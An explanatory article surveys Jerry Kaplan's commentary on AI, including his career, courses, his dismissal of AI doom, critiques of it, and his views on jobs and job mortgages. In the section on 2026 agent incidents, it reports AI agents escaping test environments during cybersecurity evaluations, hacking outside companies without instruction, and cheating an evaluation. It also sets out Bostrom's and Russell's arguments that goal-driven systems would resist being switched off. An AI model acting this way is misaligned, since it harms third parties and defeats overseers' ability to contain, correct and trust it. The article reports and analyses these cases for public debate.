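# Jerry Kaplan's public commentary on artificial intelligence

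## Who Jerry Kaplan is and how he addresses the public

Jerry Kaplan (born 1952) is an American computer scientist, entrepreneur and author who teaches the social and economic impact of artificial intelligence (AI) at Stanford University. He has written three books on AI for general readers, published in 2015, 2016 and 2024, and has presented their arguments to radio listeners, software engineers, foreign-policy audiences and students. He believes that AI continues the long history of automation and that machines will not rise up against people. He thinks the hard problems concern work, wealth and how machines behave around people.

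### Career

Kaplan studied the history and philosophy of science at the University of Chicago and then earned a doctorate in computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania in 1979. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, an interview for the online magazine Quillette, Lehmann (2026) calls it one of the first PhDs in the field. Kaplan spent the next two years as a researcher at Stanford, where he knew John McCarthy, the mathematician who coined the term "artificial intelligence".

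He then went into business, and the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Jerry Kaplan*, a Stanford staff profile, lists his companies. He co-founded Teknowledge, an early seller of expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), which went public in 1986. In 1987 he became founding chief executive of GO Corporation, which built pen-operated tablet computers about two decades before the market was ready for them. He co-founded Onsale, an internet auction site, in 1994 and it went public in 1997. He ran Winster, a social games company, for eight years from 2004. The Carnegie Council's *Jerry Kaplan* also lists inventions, including the Synergy, an all-digital keyboard instrument, and Lotus Agenda, a program for organising personal information. His first book, *Startup* (1995), is a memoir of GO.

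Kaplan's record is strong, but only part of it is in AI. His work on tablets, auctions and games was in other areas, and Teknowledge belonged to a generation of AI that worked very differently from today's. According to the profile, he has more than twenty refereed papers, and the journals on the Carnegie Council's list cover databases and computer music as well as AI. So he speaks with authority about how technology companies work and how the AI field has oversold itself in the past. He is a well-informed teacher on the inner workings of current models, but his public standing does not rest on his own research into them.

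Kaplan's title varies by source. Asia Business Daily's *Who is Professor Kaplan... New Book Addressing AI Curiosities Coming Soon* calls him a Stanford professor. CDDRL, Stanford's centre for the study of democracy, once announced him as an adjunct professor who would work with the political scientists Francis Fukuyama and Larry Diamond on the internet, social media and democracy. The Freeman Spogli Institute now lists him as an adjunct lecturer in computer science and in its master's programme in international policy.

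### The ideas his audiences need

Kaplan began a talk at Google, given to promote his 2015 book, with a history of AI. The language-learning site VoiceTube carries the transcript. In 1956 McCarthy hosted a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy favored symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit logical rules. A medical program might have a rule that fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis, and combine it with hundreds of others to reach a diagnosis. Kaplan thinks later researchers were too quick to dismiss the approach, since programs still use it to plan driving routes, lay out factories and check the designs of computer chips.

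In machine learning, the program extracts patterns from large collections of data instead of following rules written by hand. Kaplan traces one branch of it to Frank Rosenblatt, a Cornell professor who in the late 1950s connected 400 photocells to 1,000 simple units he called perceptrons. After 50 trials the machine could tell whether a card had a square on its left or right side. Rosenblatt told *The New York Times* that such machines would one day be conscious. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert attacked the idea in a book that, by Kaplan's account, cut off funding for more than a decade. Machine learning came back once computers had become, by Kaplan's figure, a million times faster and the internet had filled with data to learn from. Kaplan concludes that programs and children learn differently, because engineers show a program a million pictures to teach it to recognise cats, while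 a three-year-old needs somebody to point at one cat.

He also told the Google engineers that symbolic programs suit abstract reasoning while machine learning suits perception and noisy data. This is now out of date. Generative AI, the subject of his 2024 book, is machine learning that produces text, images and other material, and it now handles mathematics and programming, which are abstract reasoning by any ordinary measure. When an audience member asked whether machines might come to learn as babies do, Kaplan allowed that some future software could. He said this would be one more step in a long line of automated tasks and would not make the machine human-like. His larger argument can therefore hold even though he was wrong about what each technique does well.

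Three more terms come from the debate about where AI is heading. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. This is hard because a system trained to close customer complaints, for example, may learn to close them without solving anything. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People who worry about that risk mostly worry about a superintelligence whose aims differ from what its makers intended. None of these definitions requires a machine to be conscious or resentful, whereas the story Kaplan likes to ridicule is usually one in which the machine comes alive.

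### Books, essays, talks and interviews

Kaplan's commentary on AI reached a broad public before his first book on the subject did. *Jerry Kaplan*, WNYC's list of his appearances on the New York public radio station, shows that he was on the air on 18 April and again on 8 August 2014. The segment, WNYC Studios' *Engineering Intelligence*, was about whether machines can think, and Kaplan explained why engineers tend to be untroubled by philosophers' objections.

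In *Humans Need Not Apply* (Yale University Press, 2015), Kaplan turned to jobs and inequality. *The Economist* named it one of the year's best books on science and technology. He returned to WNYC on 5 August 2015 to discuss driverless cars and lost jobs. He also recorded a podcast interview that year, which The Hedgehog and the Fox released as *Jerry Kaplan* (2017) after a false news story about Facebook's robots inventing a private language reminded the host of it. He presented the book at Google and at Microsoft's research arm. According to the abstract in Microsoft's *Humans Need Not Apply*, an age of affluence and leisure will follow a transition that may be "protracted and brutal", a phrase he also used at Google. In January 2016 he gave a version of the talk to people interested in ethics and foreign policy, which is available as the Carnegie Council's *Humans Need Not Apply* (2016).

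The second AI book, *Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* (Oxford University Press, 2016), is a general primer. Kaplan presented it that November, again at the Carnegie Council, where the host introduced him as someone who would demystify the subject (the transcript is in Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016)). He presented it again on 17 January 2017 at the Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in California. The announcement for that event, the Commonwealth Club's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), predicts that machines will eventually "pursue goals independent of their creators", although Kaplan had told the Google audience that robots have no independent goals or desires. A publicist may have written the announcement, but people who came because of it would have expected a speaker with different views.

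In a 2017 essay, Kaplan argued against the fear of hostile machines, and in 2018 he was interviewed in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* The forum of Le Cercle des économistes, a French association of economists, has also listed him as a speaker.

ChatGPT and its rivals led Kaplan to write another book. Before it appeared, he talked to Fukuyama on the Democracy IRL podcast, in *How Generative AI Will Revolutionize Everything*. The producers billed the episode as an account of why he had "suddenly decided" that generative AI was a big deal. He then gave interviews to the Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily in December 2023 and to the American book trade magazine Publishers Weekly, which published *Generative AI Will Save Us Not Destroy Us* (2024) on 29 January. Oxford published *Generative Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* on 19 February. Two days later he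 was on Colorado radio, and on 6 March he returned to the Commonwealth Club (2024), where everyone attending in person got a free copy. He also gave an interview to the company magazine of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, headlined *This is gonna change everything*. The latest major interview is Lehmann's, which Quillette published on 8 October 2026 after weeks of alarmed news coverage about AI.

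Kaplan has also written opinion pieces for *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, including one in the *Times* on autonomous weapons. At least one *Journal* essay, "Your Chatbot Concierge Will Expect a Tip", was part of the promotion for his 2024 book. The Colorado station KOA links to it as his recent piece on its page *Tech Entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan On What Every Needs To Know About AI* (2024).

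Kaplan changed his mind in 2023 less than the podcast's billing suggests. According to Kirkus Reviews, he foresees a "new Renaissance" in his new book, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and ranks the technology with the wheel, the printing press, the light bulb and penicillin. But he had already compared AI's likely impact to the invention of the wheel when he spoke at Google, and said he was not exaggerating. He still rejected the idea of a robot uprising, but his estimate of the technology itself seems to have changed. At Google he presented AI as a collection of separate tricks for separate tasks, which does not fit well with a general-purpose system that answers questions on almost anything.

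### The Stanford course

Kaplan began teaching about AI before he published any of his books on it. He taught a course called History and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence in autumn 2013 and expanded it a year later into CS122. Stanford University still has the CS122 syllabus online. It was a humanities course with no prerequisites. Students attended two 75-minute lectures a week, wrote three 1,500-word essays and earned three units, or four if they also gave a presentation. After a week of overview, the course spent three weeks on philosophy, three on ethics and three on law, society and the economy, then ended with a week on the future.

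John Searle, the Berkeley philosopher best known for arguing that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them, gave a guest lecture on whether a machine can have a mind. In other guest talks, Steve Omohundro, who works on AI safety, discussed autonomous technology and the greater human good, and the philosopher Patrick Lin discussed whether to deploy autonomous weapons. Kaplan himself taught "Robot Crime and Punishment" and a session on anthropomorphism (attributing human traits to things that are not human), with the films *Robot and Frank* and *Her* as homework.

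A shorter course, CS22A, was running by 2017. Omohundro gave a lecture in it on social impact and ethics on 25 May 2017 and another lecture on 8 March 2018 (Omohundro, 2018, *Stanford CS22a Social and Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*; Omohundro, 2018, *Stanford CS22a AI for a Magnificent Future*). The longer course continued alongside it for a while. *Time Out for Ethics* (Béchard, 2019), a feature in Stanford's alumni magazine, describes CS122 under the title "Artificial Intelligence—Philosophy, Ethics, and Impact" and mentions a newer topic, algorithmic bias.

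The course in the recent catalogue is the short one, listed under Stanford Law School's title, *The Social & Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, as CS 22A in computer science, SYMSYS 122 in symbolic systems and INTLPOL 200 in international policy. It runs in the winter, is worth one unit and requires no programming or other technical background. The law school and the business school have approved it for credit, though business students must enrol under SYMSYS 122 or INTLPOL 200.

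Most of the description is a list of questions. How will AI reshape labour markets, medicine, education, transport and the courts? How will democracies and autocracies use or misuse it, and will it change the balance of power between countries? Can people align it with human values? Can a machine create, or be conscious? Does the prospect of superintelligence mean that humanity is doomed? Who will benefit, and is there an AI bubble? Kaplan also promises to explain jargon such as "hallucination" (when a model confidently makes up facts) and "context rot" (when a model's answers get worse as the text it handles grows longer).

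That last term came into use only in 2025, yet the catalogue has the identical description under every year back to 2023–24, so the older entries cannot be what students saw at the time. The 2014 syllabus is a better guide to what has changed. Kaplan still asks, in almost the same words, whether the benefits will be broadly distributed or "accrue to a lucky few". In 2014 he also asked how to ensure that machines respect "our ethical principles", and now he asks how to align them with human values, the phrasing AI safety researchers use. The current description drops the question of what legal rights to grant machines and adds geopolitics, the bubble and doom by superintelligence.

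The older text is also more dramatic than Kaplan's later talks. It described humanity as on the threshold of "a unique turning point" and spoke of "turning over the keys" to systems whose reasons people might not be able to follow. Not long afterwards, Kaplan told engineers at Google to stop thinking of AI as a magical break in the history of intelligent life and to see it as a set of automation tools.

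### Open questions in class, answers in public

Outside the classroom, Kaplan has answered most of the questions on the list. He told Lehmann that the idea of machines rising up to wipe out humanity is "complete and absolute nonsense". He told the Google audience that a smartphone has no mind at all, and that machines cannot think as people do, "so far, at least". He also told them that the benefits of the machines go by default to whoever can invest in them, and that governments have to change the incentives if they want another result.

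The guest list is better evidence of an open mind than the catalogue descriptions, which are advertisements. A teacher who asks whether the human race is doomed may well argue that it isn't. Kaplan invited Omohundro, who works on the safety of advanced AI, in 2014, 2017 and 2018, and put his paper on the reading list. Students could therefore hear the case for worrying from someone who believed it, while radio listeners and readers of Kaplan's opinion pieces mostly get his own conclusions.

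Kaplan sounds much the same to both audiences when he discusses what people might do with the technology. When someone at Google asked whether a machine could take over the world by means other than human-like intelligence, he called it a very dangerous issue and talked about cheap weapons in the hands of dictators and terrorists, some of which could "wipe out humanity at a very low cost". In 2019 he told Béchard that AI had developed as a free-for-all without professional standards, and that his students most needed to learn how much harm it could do in the wrong hands.

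## Why Kaplan says machines will not turn on humanity

Kaplan blames much of the fear of hostile machines on the name "artificial intelligence", which comes from the title of a summer workshop. He argues that the name led people to imagine human-like minds, when machines do human tasks by quite different means. Their successes come from many separate tools, not from one growing intelligence. He sees no evidence that any of these tools is on the way to sentience, so he concludes that they have no mind that could rebel. He made this case in two talks at the Carnegie Council in 2016, and most compactly in *AI's PR Problem* (2017), an essay for *MIT Technology Review*.

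### An unlucky name

McCarthy was a junior professor when he planned the Dartmouth workshop, while Norbert Wiener of MIT was world famous for cybernetics, his term for the study of control systems. Kaplan told the Carnegie Council in January 2016 that McCarthy did not want the workshop mistaken for another cybernetics conference, so he coined the term "artificial intelligence". Kaplan calls this "one of the great marketing coups of all time", though an accidental one. Speaking there again late that year, he said that nobody would be worried if McCarthy had called the field "logical programming" or "symbolic systems".

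In the essay, Kaplan suggests the term "anthropic computing", which would cover biologically inspired systems, machines that mimic human form or abilities, and programs that interact with people in natural ways. This is a strange choice for someone arguing against anthropomorphism, since "anthropic" means "to do with humans".

Kaplan is probably right that the name helped Hollywood, but where a fear comes from doesn't settle whether it is justified. Wiener also complicates Kaplan's account, because he reached a similar concern through cybernetics. In 1960 he warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, which is roughly what AI safety researchers worry about now.

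### Other means, separate tools

A calculator used to be a person, usually a woman, who did arithmetic as a skilled, well-paid job. When engineers built machines around the Second World War that were faster and more accurate than human calculators, people thought the machines were intelligent. Companies now give calculators away at trade shows. Kaplan tells the same story about the Jacquard loom of the early 1800s, which wove intricate patterns from punched cards and did the work of weavers who had trained for years. The weavers may well have thought that such machines could soon do anything.

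Kaplan's more recent example is translation. A human translator learns two languages and two cultures, while a program looks for correlations in millions of texts paired with their translations. When his host suggested in late 2016 that recognising pictures must involve imagination, he answered that birds inspired airplanes, but an airplane isn't a very advanced bird.

These comparisons show that a machine can do a clever person's job without resembling that person, but they don't show that the machine is safe, or that its abilities are limited, since an airplane is much faster than any bird.

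Kaplan's claim that AI is a set of separate tools matters more, because it is about where the technology is going. He wrote that the Google program that won at Go in 2016 was not a refined version of the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A car's lane-departure warning works quite differently from its route planner. He told the Carnegie Council that someone who couldn't see into a kitchen might imagine an incredible mechanical chef in there, when it holds only a lot of gadgets. He made the same comparison to the technology writer Byron Reese, saying that nobody who owns a toaster, an oven and a microwave should conclude that a robot cook is on the way (Reese, in *Author Jerry Kaplan talks Artificial Intelligence with Gigaom*).

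Kaplan also doesn't think anyone can place machines on a scale of intelligence. A woman in the January audience had heard that a Google system had an IQ of 70 and that machines might one day reach 6,000. Kaplan called such numbers meaningless, since people have many kinds of intelligence and a machine that does sums quickly isn't using any of them. He still holds this view. In his late July 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he compares intelligence to beauty or virtue and cites the psychologist Howard Gardner's 1983 theory of multiple intelligences. One reader asked in a comment what this had to do with anything, and whether Kaplan denied that the systems were getting better at programming, writing and mathematics. The objection is fair, because a system can become dangerous by getting better at many tasks, whether or not its overall ability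 can be measured by a single number.

The last step in Kaplan's argument is that machines have no inner life. In the 2017 essay, he finds "no persuasive evidence" that they are on a path toward sentience and concludes that "there is no 'they'" to come for anyone. He told the January audience that a laundry-folding robot might learn how its owner likes socks folded and when not to wake the household, but it won't wake up one day wanting to play in the concert halls of Europe. He also says that nobody knows what consciousness is, and he has called machine sentience "fundamentally a religious question". These two positions are hard to reconcile, because nobody is well placed to say how far machines are from consciousness without knowing what it is.

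### The reply to Hawking, Musk and Gates

Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* collects the warnings from famous people that Kaplan had to answer in 2016. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates said he was also concerned.

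Kaplan's first answer was that none of the people giving these warnings was an expert. He said Hawking was a remarkable physicist who was repeating what others had told him. Kaplan told Reese that nearly everybody in Stanford's AI lab would say they didn't see how the warnings related to their own work, but that these were smart guys and maybe they knew something.

In his second answer, Kaplan said that computers can certainly be dangerous, but that a machine that does harm is "a design mistake" and "an engineering problem". If self-driving cars keep running people over, he argued, someone has designed them badly and should fix them, and talk of robots coming to kill people adds nothing.

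Michael Kaufman, an audience member, pointed out that Kaplan had mostly questioned Hawking's and Musk's credentials, and asked for three or four actual reasons. Kaplan repeated his point about separate tools. He compared the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (a machine that could handle any intellectual task) to alchemy, and progress towards it to climbing a tree to reach the Moon. When Kaufman asked about the next 80 or 100 years, Kaplan made a much weaker claim than his ridicule suggests. He said he couldn't tell what would happen in that time, only that superintelligence would need something very different from what engineers were currently doing.

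The point about expertise has aged badly, because in September 2026 the alarm came from inside the companies that build the most advanced systems. Franzen (2026) writes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that it started when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from its rival Anthropic on 8 September and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the technology.

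These people could all be wrong, as Franzen thinks they are. He worries more about humans using AI to oppress and kill each other. But nobody can dismiss them as outsiders repeating what they have read. Kaplan now talks about their motives instead. He wrote in July that alarming stories about Anthropic's models benefit the company as free publicity before it sells shares, and he told Lehmann in October that the people in the debate "all have different interests". Such motives might explain a chief executive's essay, but they are a poor explanation for an employee quitting.

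### Harm without resentment

Bostrom argues that a very capable system pursuing a goal its makers specified badly would tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. The machine wouldn't have to come alive, resent its treatment or feel anything at all. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, compares humanity to an ant heap on a building site, where the builders have nothing against the ants and are just putting up a skyscraper. Newport quotes this passage in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* in order to disagree with it.

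Audience members have raised versions of this point with Kaplan. The woman who asked about IQ also said that machines could learn to do bad things, including killing people, "regardless of consciousness or not". Kaplan replied at length about IQ and what "learning" means, but did not address whether machines could learn to kill.

Kaplan came closer to addressing Bostrom's argument when someone brought up HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As he retold the plot, HAL decides that its mission is so important that it should kill the crew. He found this laughable, and asked how hard it could be for an engineer to build in the rule that killing people is not a good idea and that the machine must pursue its mission within normal human conventions. But the HAL he described is almost exactly Bostrom's machine, since it kills to achieve its goal and not out of resentment. Kaplan added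 that the field was working on building such conventions into machines, which he treats as a design requirement but alignment researchers consider an unsolved problem.

Both sides think that machines can do great harm, that people cause this harm by building or instructing them badly, and that the remedy is technical work plus rules. In the Persuasion essay, Kaplan wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems, which many of the people he calls doomers would welcome. The essay answers Andrea Miotti's proposal for a treaty to ban superintelligence, which Kaplan rejects. He makes two reasonable objections to a ban, though neither bears on whether the danger exists. He says that nobody has a test that separates a superintelligent system from an ordinary one, and that a satellite photograph of a data centre can't show whether it is training AI or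 streaming films.

The disagreement is about whether ordinary testing and correction would catch a serious failure in time. Engineers normally learn from accidents, as in Kaplan's example of cars, where a bad design hurts some people and the maker then fixes it. This works as long as someone is still able to fix the problem after the first accident. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk critical of AI fears, opens with a case where no one might have been left to do so. Someone asked whether the first atomic test, in 1945, could set the atmosphere on fire, and the physicists had to work that out before the explosion.

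AI is also harder to fix than most software. Engineers can find and change a faulty rule in a symbolic program, but a machine-learning system has no such rule. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book with Yudkowsky, made this difference from traditional software part of his case in a podcast interview (Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*). Kaplan's description of misbehaviour as a bug is fine, but engineers would still need a way to remove it.

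The philosopher Nicholas Agar offers a better defence of Kaplan's optimism than Kaplan does. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) agrees with Bostrom that AI raises problems nobody can yet solve, but he separates those that people can rationally expect to solve from those they cannot. On that view, the case for optimism depends on whether alignment is the first kind of problem, which Kaplan simply assumes.

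### What happened to the bag of tools

In March 2017 Kaplan wrote that it was a mistake to think the tools were "growing ever smarter", and that this was "not happening". One of his main pieces of evidence was that chess and Go had needed different programs. By the end of that year Google's AI lab DeepMind had AlphaZero, a single learning method that mastered both, so his claim was wrong, or at best true for a few more months. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* later cited AlphaZero against the idea that AI is narrow. It argued that a method that can learn any board game isn't fully general, but is clearly more general than a formula that predicts parole decisions, and that researchers were already trying to extend it to video games and beyond. As of 2026, one model can write software, do mathematics, draft a legal argument and look for security holes.

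Kaplan seems to have dropped the gadget argument without saying so. In December 2023, two months before his book on generative AI came out, he told Asia Business Daily that AI was still "pure and simple automation", though the interview's headline called AI a turning point in human history. His 2026 essay doesn't mention gadgets. In it, he is delighted that researchers in physics, chemistry, medicine, mathematics and even history tell him AI is transforming their work. He also now attributes the victories at chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* to the computer's ability to explore possibilities quickly and systematically. In 2016 his point was that engineers had solved those problems "in very different ways".

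Kaplan can give up the claim that machines will stay narrow and keep his conclusion. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do more or less that in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they can accept that AI is general and transformative without treating it as a separate species. Their position is stronger than Kaplan's old one because it doesn't depend on that claim.

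His newer arguments are about self-improvement. He calls it "entirely feasible" that AI systems will improve themselves, and sees this as the end point of a long development in programming, from machine-level commands through languages such as Fortran to plain English. But he thinks improvement always runs into a limit. In his example, he can cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but he can't make it fetch the page before the user asks. This is true, but the browser is by then a hundred times faster, so a limit is reassuring only if we know roughly where it is.

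He also asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and see how much more plausible the sentence becomes. He says the same AI that could help design a deadly virus could help design the vaccine. That may be true, though the virus can spread while people are still making and delivering the vaccine. The good that AI might do is a reason not to ban it, but it doesn't make the harm less likely.

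### The agent incidents of 2026

Kaplan published the Persuasion essay the day after news broke of an incident that tests his argument better than any film. The incident involved AI agents, systems that take actions such as running software or using accounts as well as producing text. OpenAI had been testing whether its model could carry out cyberattacks. By Kaplan's account, the company switched off the safeguards meant to prevent this and told the program to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The program identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts an online library of AI software, as a place that might have useful material. It got out of its supposedly secure test environment through flaws in both companies' systems and took what it needed to "cheat the evaluation". Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and both companies fixed the flaws.

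Kaplan thinks the AI's escape proves his point that machines will not turn on humanity. After escaping, the AI finished its task and reported the results, and did not "fly like a bird and live large". He concludes that "there is no 'them'" and that people are to blame if someone tells an AI to do something terrible.

Kaplan is right to reject the story of a machine that wants its freedom, but the incident supports Bostrom's argument. Someone gave a capable system a goal, and the system reached it by breaking into a company that nobody had told it to attack. Brangham and Norris stressed this in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, on the American public broadcaster PBS, reporting that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had violated restrictions and hacked another company "without being told to do so". It is also generous to say that the program dutifully finished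 its task, since it cheated to do so.

Kaplan's definitions make his claim that machines will not turn on humanity hard to test. He writes that a self-improving AI can "by definition" only get better at carrying out the goals people set, and that anything else is a bug. Under that definition, no behaviour, however destructive, could count against his claim. He also says computers are more transparent than ever because people can now click on a chatbot's "thinking" display and read its deliberations. By his own account, though, it was the victim, Hugging Face, that noticed the break-in.

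More cases followed, in what Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, called a "cockroach summer", because one sighting usually means an infestation. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, Meta disclosed that its own had hacked one, and OpenAI had to admit that its agents had also got into a German wiki. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds Google DeepMind to the list of companies whose agents escaped containment, in each case during a cybersecurity evaluation. The testers had asked for hacking, and in the Hugging Face case they had turned the safeguards off, so these incidents are weaker evidence of how agents behave on ordinary tasks, such as booking a flight. But they do show that several leading companies could not reliably contain their agents during tests they had designed themselves.

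Several commentators agree with Kaplan about the language but are more worried than he is. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues, and reports that researchers increasingly want AI development to slow down. In an interview carried by Iowa PBS, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, blamed OpenAI's poor security, which he called "amateur hour". His criticism fits Kaplan's view that misbehaving machines are an engineering problem, but that view is not very reassuring if one of the world's richest AI companies gets basic engineering wrong.

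In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, published in Quillette, Korman (2026) drew a similar lesson from an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal in Australia. He argued that the real danger is mundane and that the companies make it worse by fixating on a coming machine god. But the breach is also evidence on whether people catch failures in time. It happened in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but a more capable agent could do more harm in three months.

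Two weeks after Korman's article, Kaplan dismissed the idea of a machine uprising as nonsense in his interview with Quillette. He called the public debate "a real clown show" and said people should focus on near-term, obvious risks. He told Lehmann that chatbots are like a dog that can bark but can't bite, but that agents are different. He thinks people should worry about issues including cybersecurity and product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for the harm their products do. The two also discussed whether AI could ever be conscious.

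The dog is a better image than the kitchen because, like Bostrom and Russell, it places the danger in what a system can do rather than in what it might feel. Product liability also fits the dog image, since a company that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins has a good reason to prevent them. But courts award damages after the harm, so the threat of a lawsuit works best for accidents that both the company and its victims survive.

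## Jobs, wealth and retraining

Kaplan thinks the fear of hostile machines distracts people from the more ordinary danger that automation may advance faster than workers can adapt. He laid out the argument for the Carnegie Council in January 2016. When a machine takes over the tasks that made a worker valuable, the worker's skill loses its market value. New jobs appear, but they require different skills, so the displaced worker can't fill them. Economists call this structural unemployment. The money goes to whoever could afford the machines. In the Industrial Revolution, weavers lost their jobs and mill owners got rich, and Kaplan expects companies like Google and Facebook to profit in the same way this time.

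He said this would happen in "the next couple of decades", to office workers as well as manual ones. When his host asked whether people should still be making robots, he said "absolutely", because the machines create the wealth. He doesn't think engineers owe anything special to the people they put out of work. In an interview with Route Fifty (2016), a news site for American state and local officials, he said that looking after those workers was a job for government.

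Kaplan's 2015 book, *Humans Need Not Apply*, names two kinds of machines. "Forged laborers" combine sensors with moving parts to do physical work, such as painting a house. "Synthetic intellects" find patterns in huge amounts of data and act on them, as automatic trading programs do (getAbstract's summary explains both terms). Kaplan thinks these machines threaten so many occupations because much skilled work is less mysterious than it looks. He told Route Fifty that truck drivers and surgeons both spend much of their time acting as human sensors, taking in a situation and matching it with the right response.

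The book seems to contain two different forecasts. In a passage that a reader posted on a cryptocurrency forum under the title *Interesting quote from interesting book*, Kaplan predicts serious unemployment even though there will be enough jobs, because the skills they need will change too quickly. But in a passage quoted by the bookseller Porchlight Books in *Jack Covert Selects* (2015), he writes that Karl Marx was right about workers losing to capital, and that the wealthy "will need few, if any, people to work for them". Retraining can fix a lack of skills, but if the rich don't need workers, the only thing that helps is owning some of the machines. Kaplan has a remedy for each case, but in his talks he nearly always predicts that there will be plenty of jobs.

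### What the history shows

Kaplan's confidence comes mostly from the history of farming. He told the Carnegie Council that more than 90 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1800 and that less than 2 percent do now. Elsewhere in the talk, he dated the 90 percent figure to only 150 years ago.

Kaplan's modern figure is right. Direct farm work made up 1.4 percent of American employment in 2020, according to the US Department of Agriculture. His historical figure is too high. Lebergott's *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* (1966) put the farm share of the labour force at 74 percent in 1800 and 53 percent in 1860. Lebergott later raised the 1800 figure to 83 percent, according to Weiss's *U.S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860* (1992), which gives its own estimates of 74 and 56 percent. So 150 years before Kaplan's talk, a little over half of American workers were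 on farms. Kaplan's book is more accurate, giving a fall from 80 percent in the early 1800s to 1.5 percent.

The bigger problem is that a falling share doesn't mean people were losing their jobs. By Lebergott's count, the number of Americans working on farms rose from 1.4 million in 1800 to 11.8 million in 1910. Farming's share fell because other industries added workers faster. The number of farm workers then took 50 years to fall by half.

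This supports Kaplan's warning about speed. He compares automation to global warming, which is dangerous because it leaves so little time to adapt, and asks what would have happened if the move off the farm had taken two decades instead of two centuries. The real transition was even gentler than he says. But that also makes it a poor guide to how a fast one would end, so it does little to support his being "supremely confident" that the future is bright, at least "eventually".

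He also said that the American economy has doubled every 40 years since 1800, when the average household had an income of $1,000 a year. That was about the level of Malawi or Mozambique when he spoke. Doubling in 40 years takes growth of about 1.75 percent a year, and five doublings turn $1,000 in 1800 into $32,000 in 2000. That is low but not unreasonable, since the Census Bureau's median household income for 2000 was about $42,000 in that year's dollars.

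Doubling every 40 years only works for income per household, but Kaplan was talking about the economy. Lebergott puts the number of workers at 1.9 million in 1800 and 74 million in 1960, or 39 times as many. If the economy had doubled every 40 years, it would have grown 16-fold over that period, and the average worker in 1960 would have produced less than half as much as a worker in 1800. The whole economy must have grown much faster than 1.75 percent a year.

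The growth wasn't steady either. Economic historians disagree about the years before 1840, but Weiss reports several who thought income per person hardly rose. Diane Lindstrom's estimate, one of the more generous he cites, is at most about 1 percent a year between 1810 and 1840. At that rate, income takes 70 years to double.

### The job mortgage

Kaplan's remedy for the skills problem is a "job mortgage", a loan secured by the borrower's future labour. It would work like a home loan in which the lender can take the house but can't pursue the owner for anything more. He contrasts this with American student loans. The government will lend money to study almost anything, he says, whether or not anyone is hiring, and he argues that graduates then owe the debt for life because even bankruptcy doesn't clear it.

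The World Economic Forum's *Could 'job mortgages' help us adapt to the digital age?* (2016) describes how a job mortgage would work. A company that expects to need a certain skill sponsors someone who is willing to learn it. That person borrows against their future income to pay for the course, and Kaplan wants the money to come from private lenders. Repayment begins when the person starts the job and can never exceed a set share of their income. If no job appears, the borrower owes only a fraction of the loan and the company covers the rest.

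Accounts differ on how much the company promises. In the World Economic Forum article, the company says it may offer the person a job, while in *The Economist*'s review of the book, it agrees to hire the person and gets a tax break in return.

In an example with invented numbers, an ordinary loan for a $20,000 course charges 6 percent interest over ten years. The job mortgage has the same terms, but it caps payments at 10 percent of income, and the borrower owes a quarter of the loan if there is no job.

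| After the course | Ordinary student loan | Job mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Job paying $45,000 | $222 a month | $222 a month (the cap would be $375) |
| Job paying $20,000 | $222 a month | $167 a month, because of the cap |
| No job | $20,000 plus interest | $5,000, with the company paying $15,000 |

Kaplan's plan saves a borrower $15,000 if they find no work and nothing if they find good work. A company that expected one in five trainees to end up without a job would lose an average of $3,000 per trainee, so the tax break would have to be worth about that much. This comparison makes Kaplan's idea look slightly better than it is, because federal student loans already offered plans that tied payments to income and forgave the balance after 20 or 25 years.

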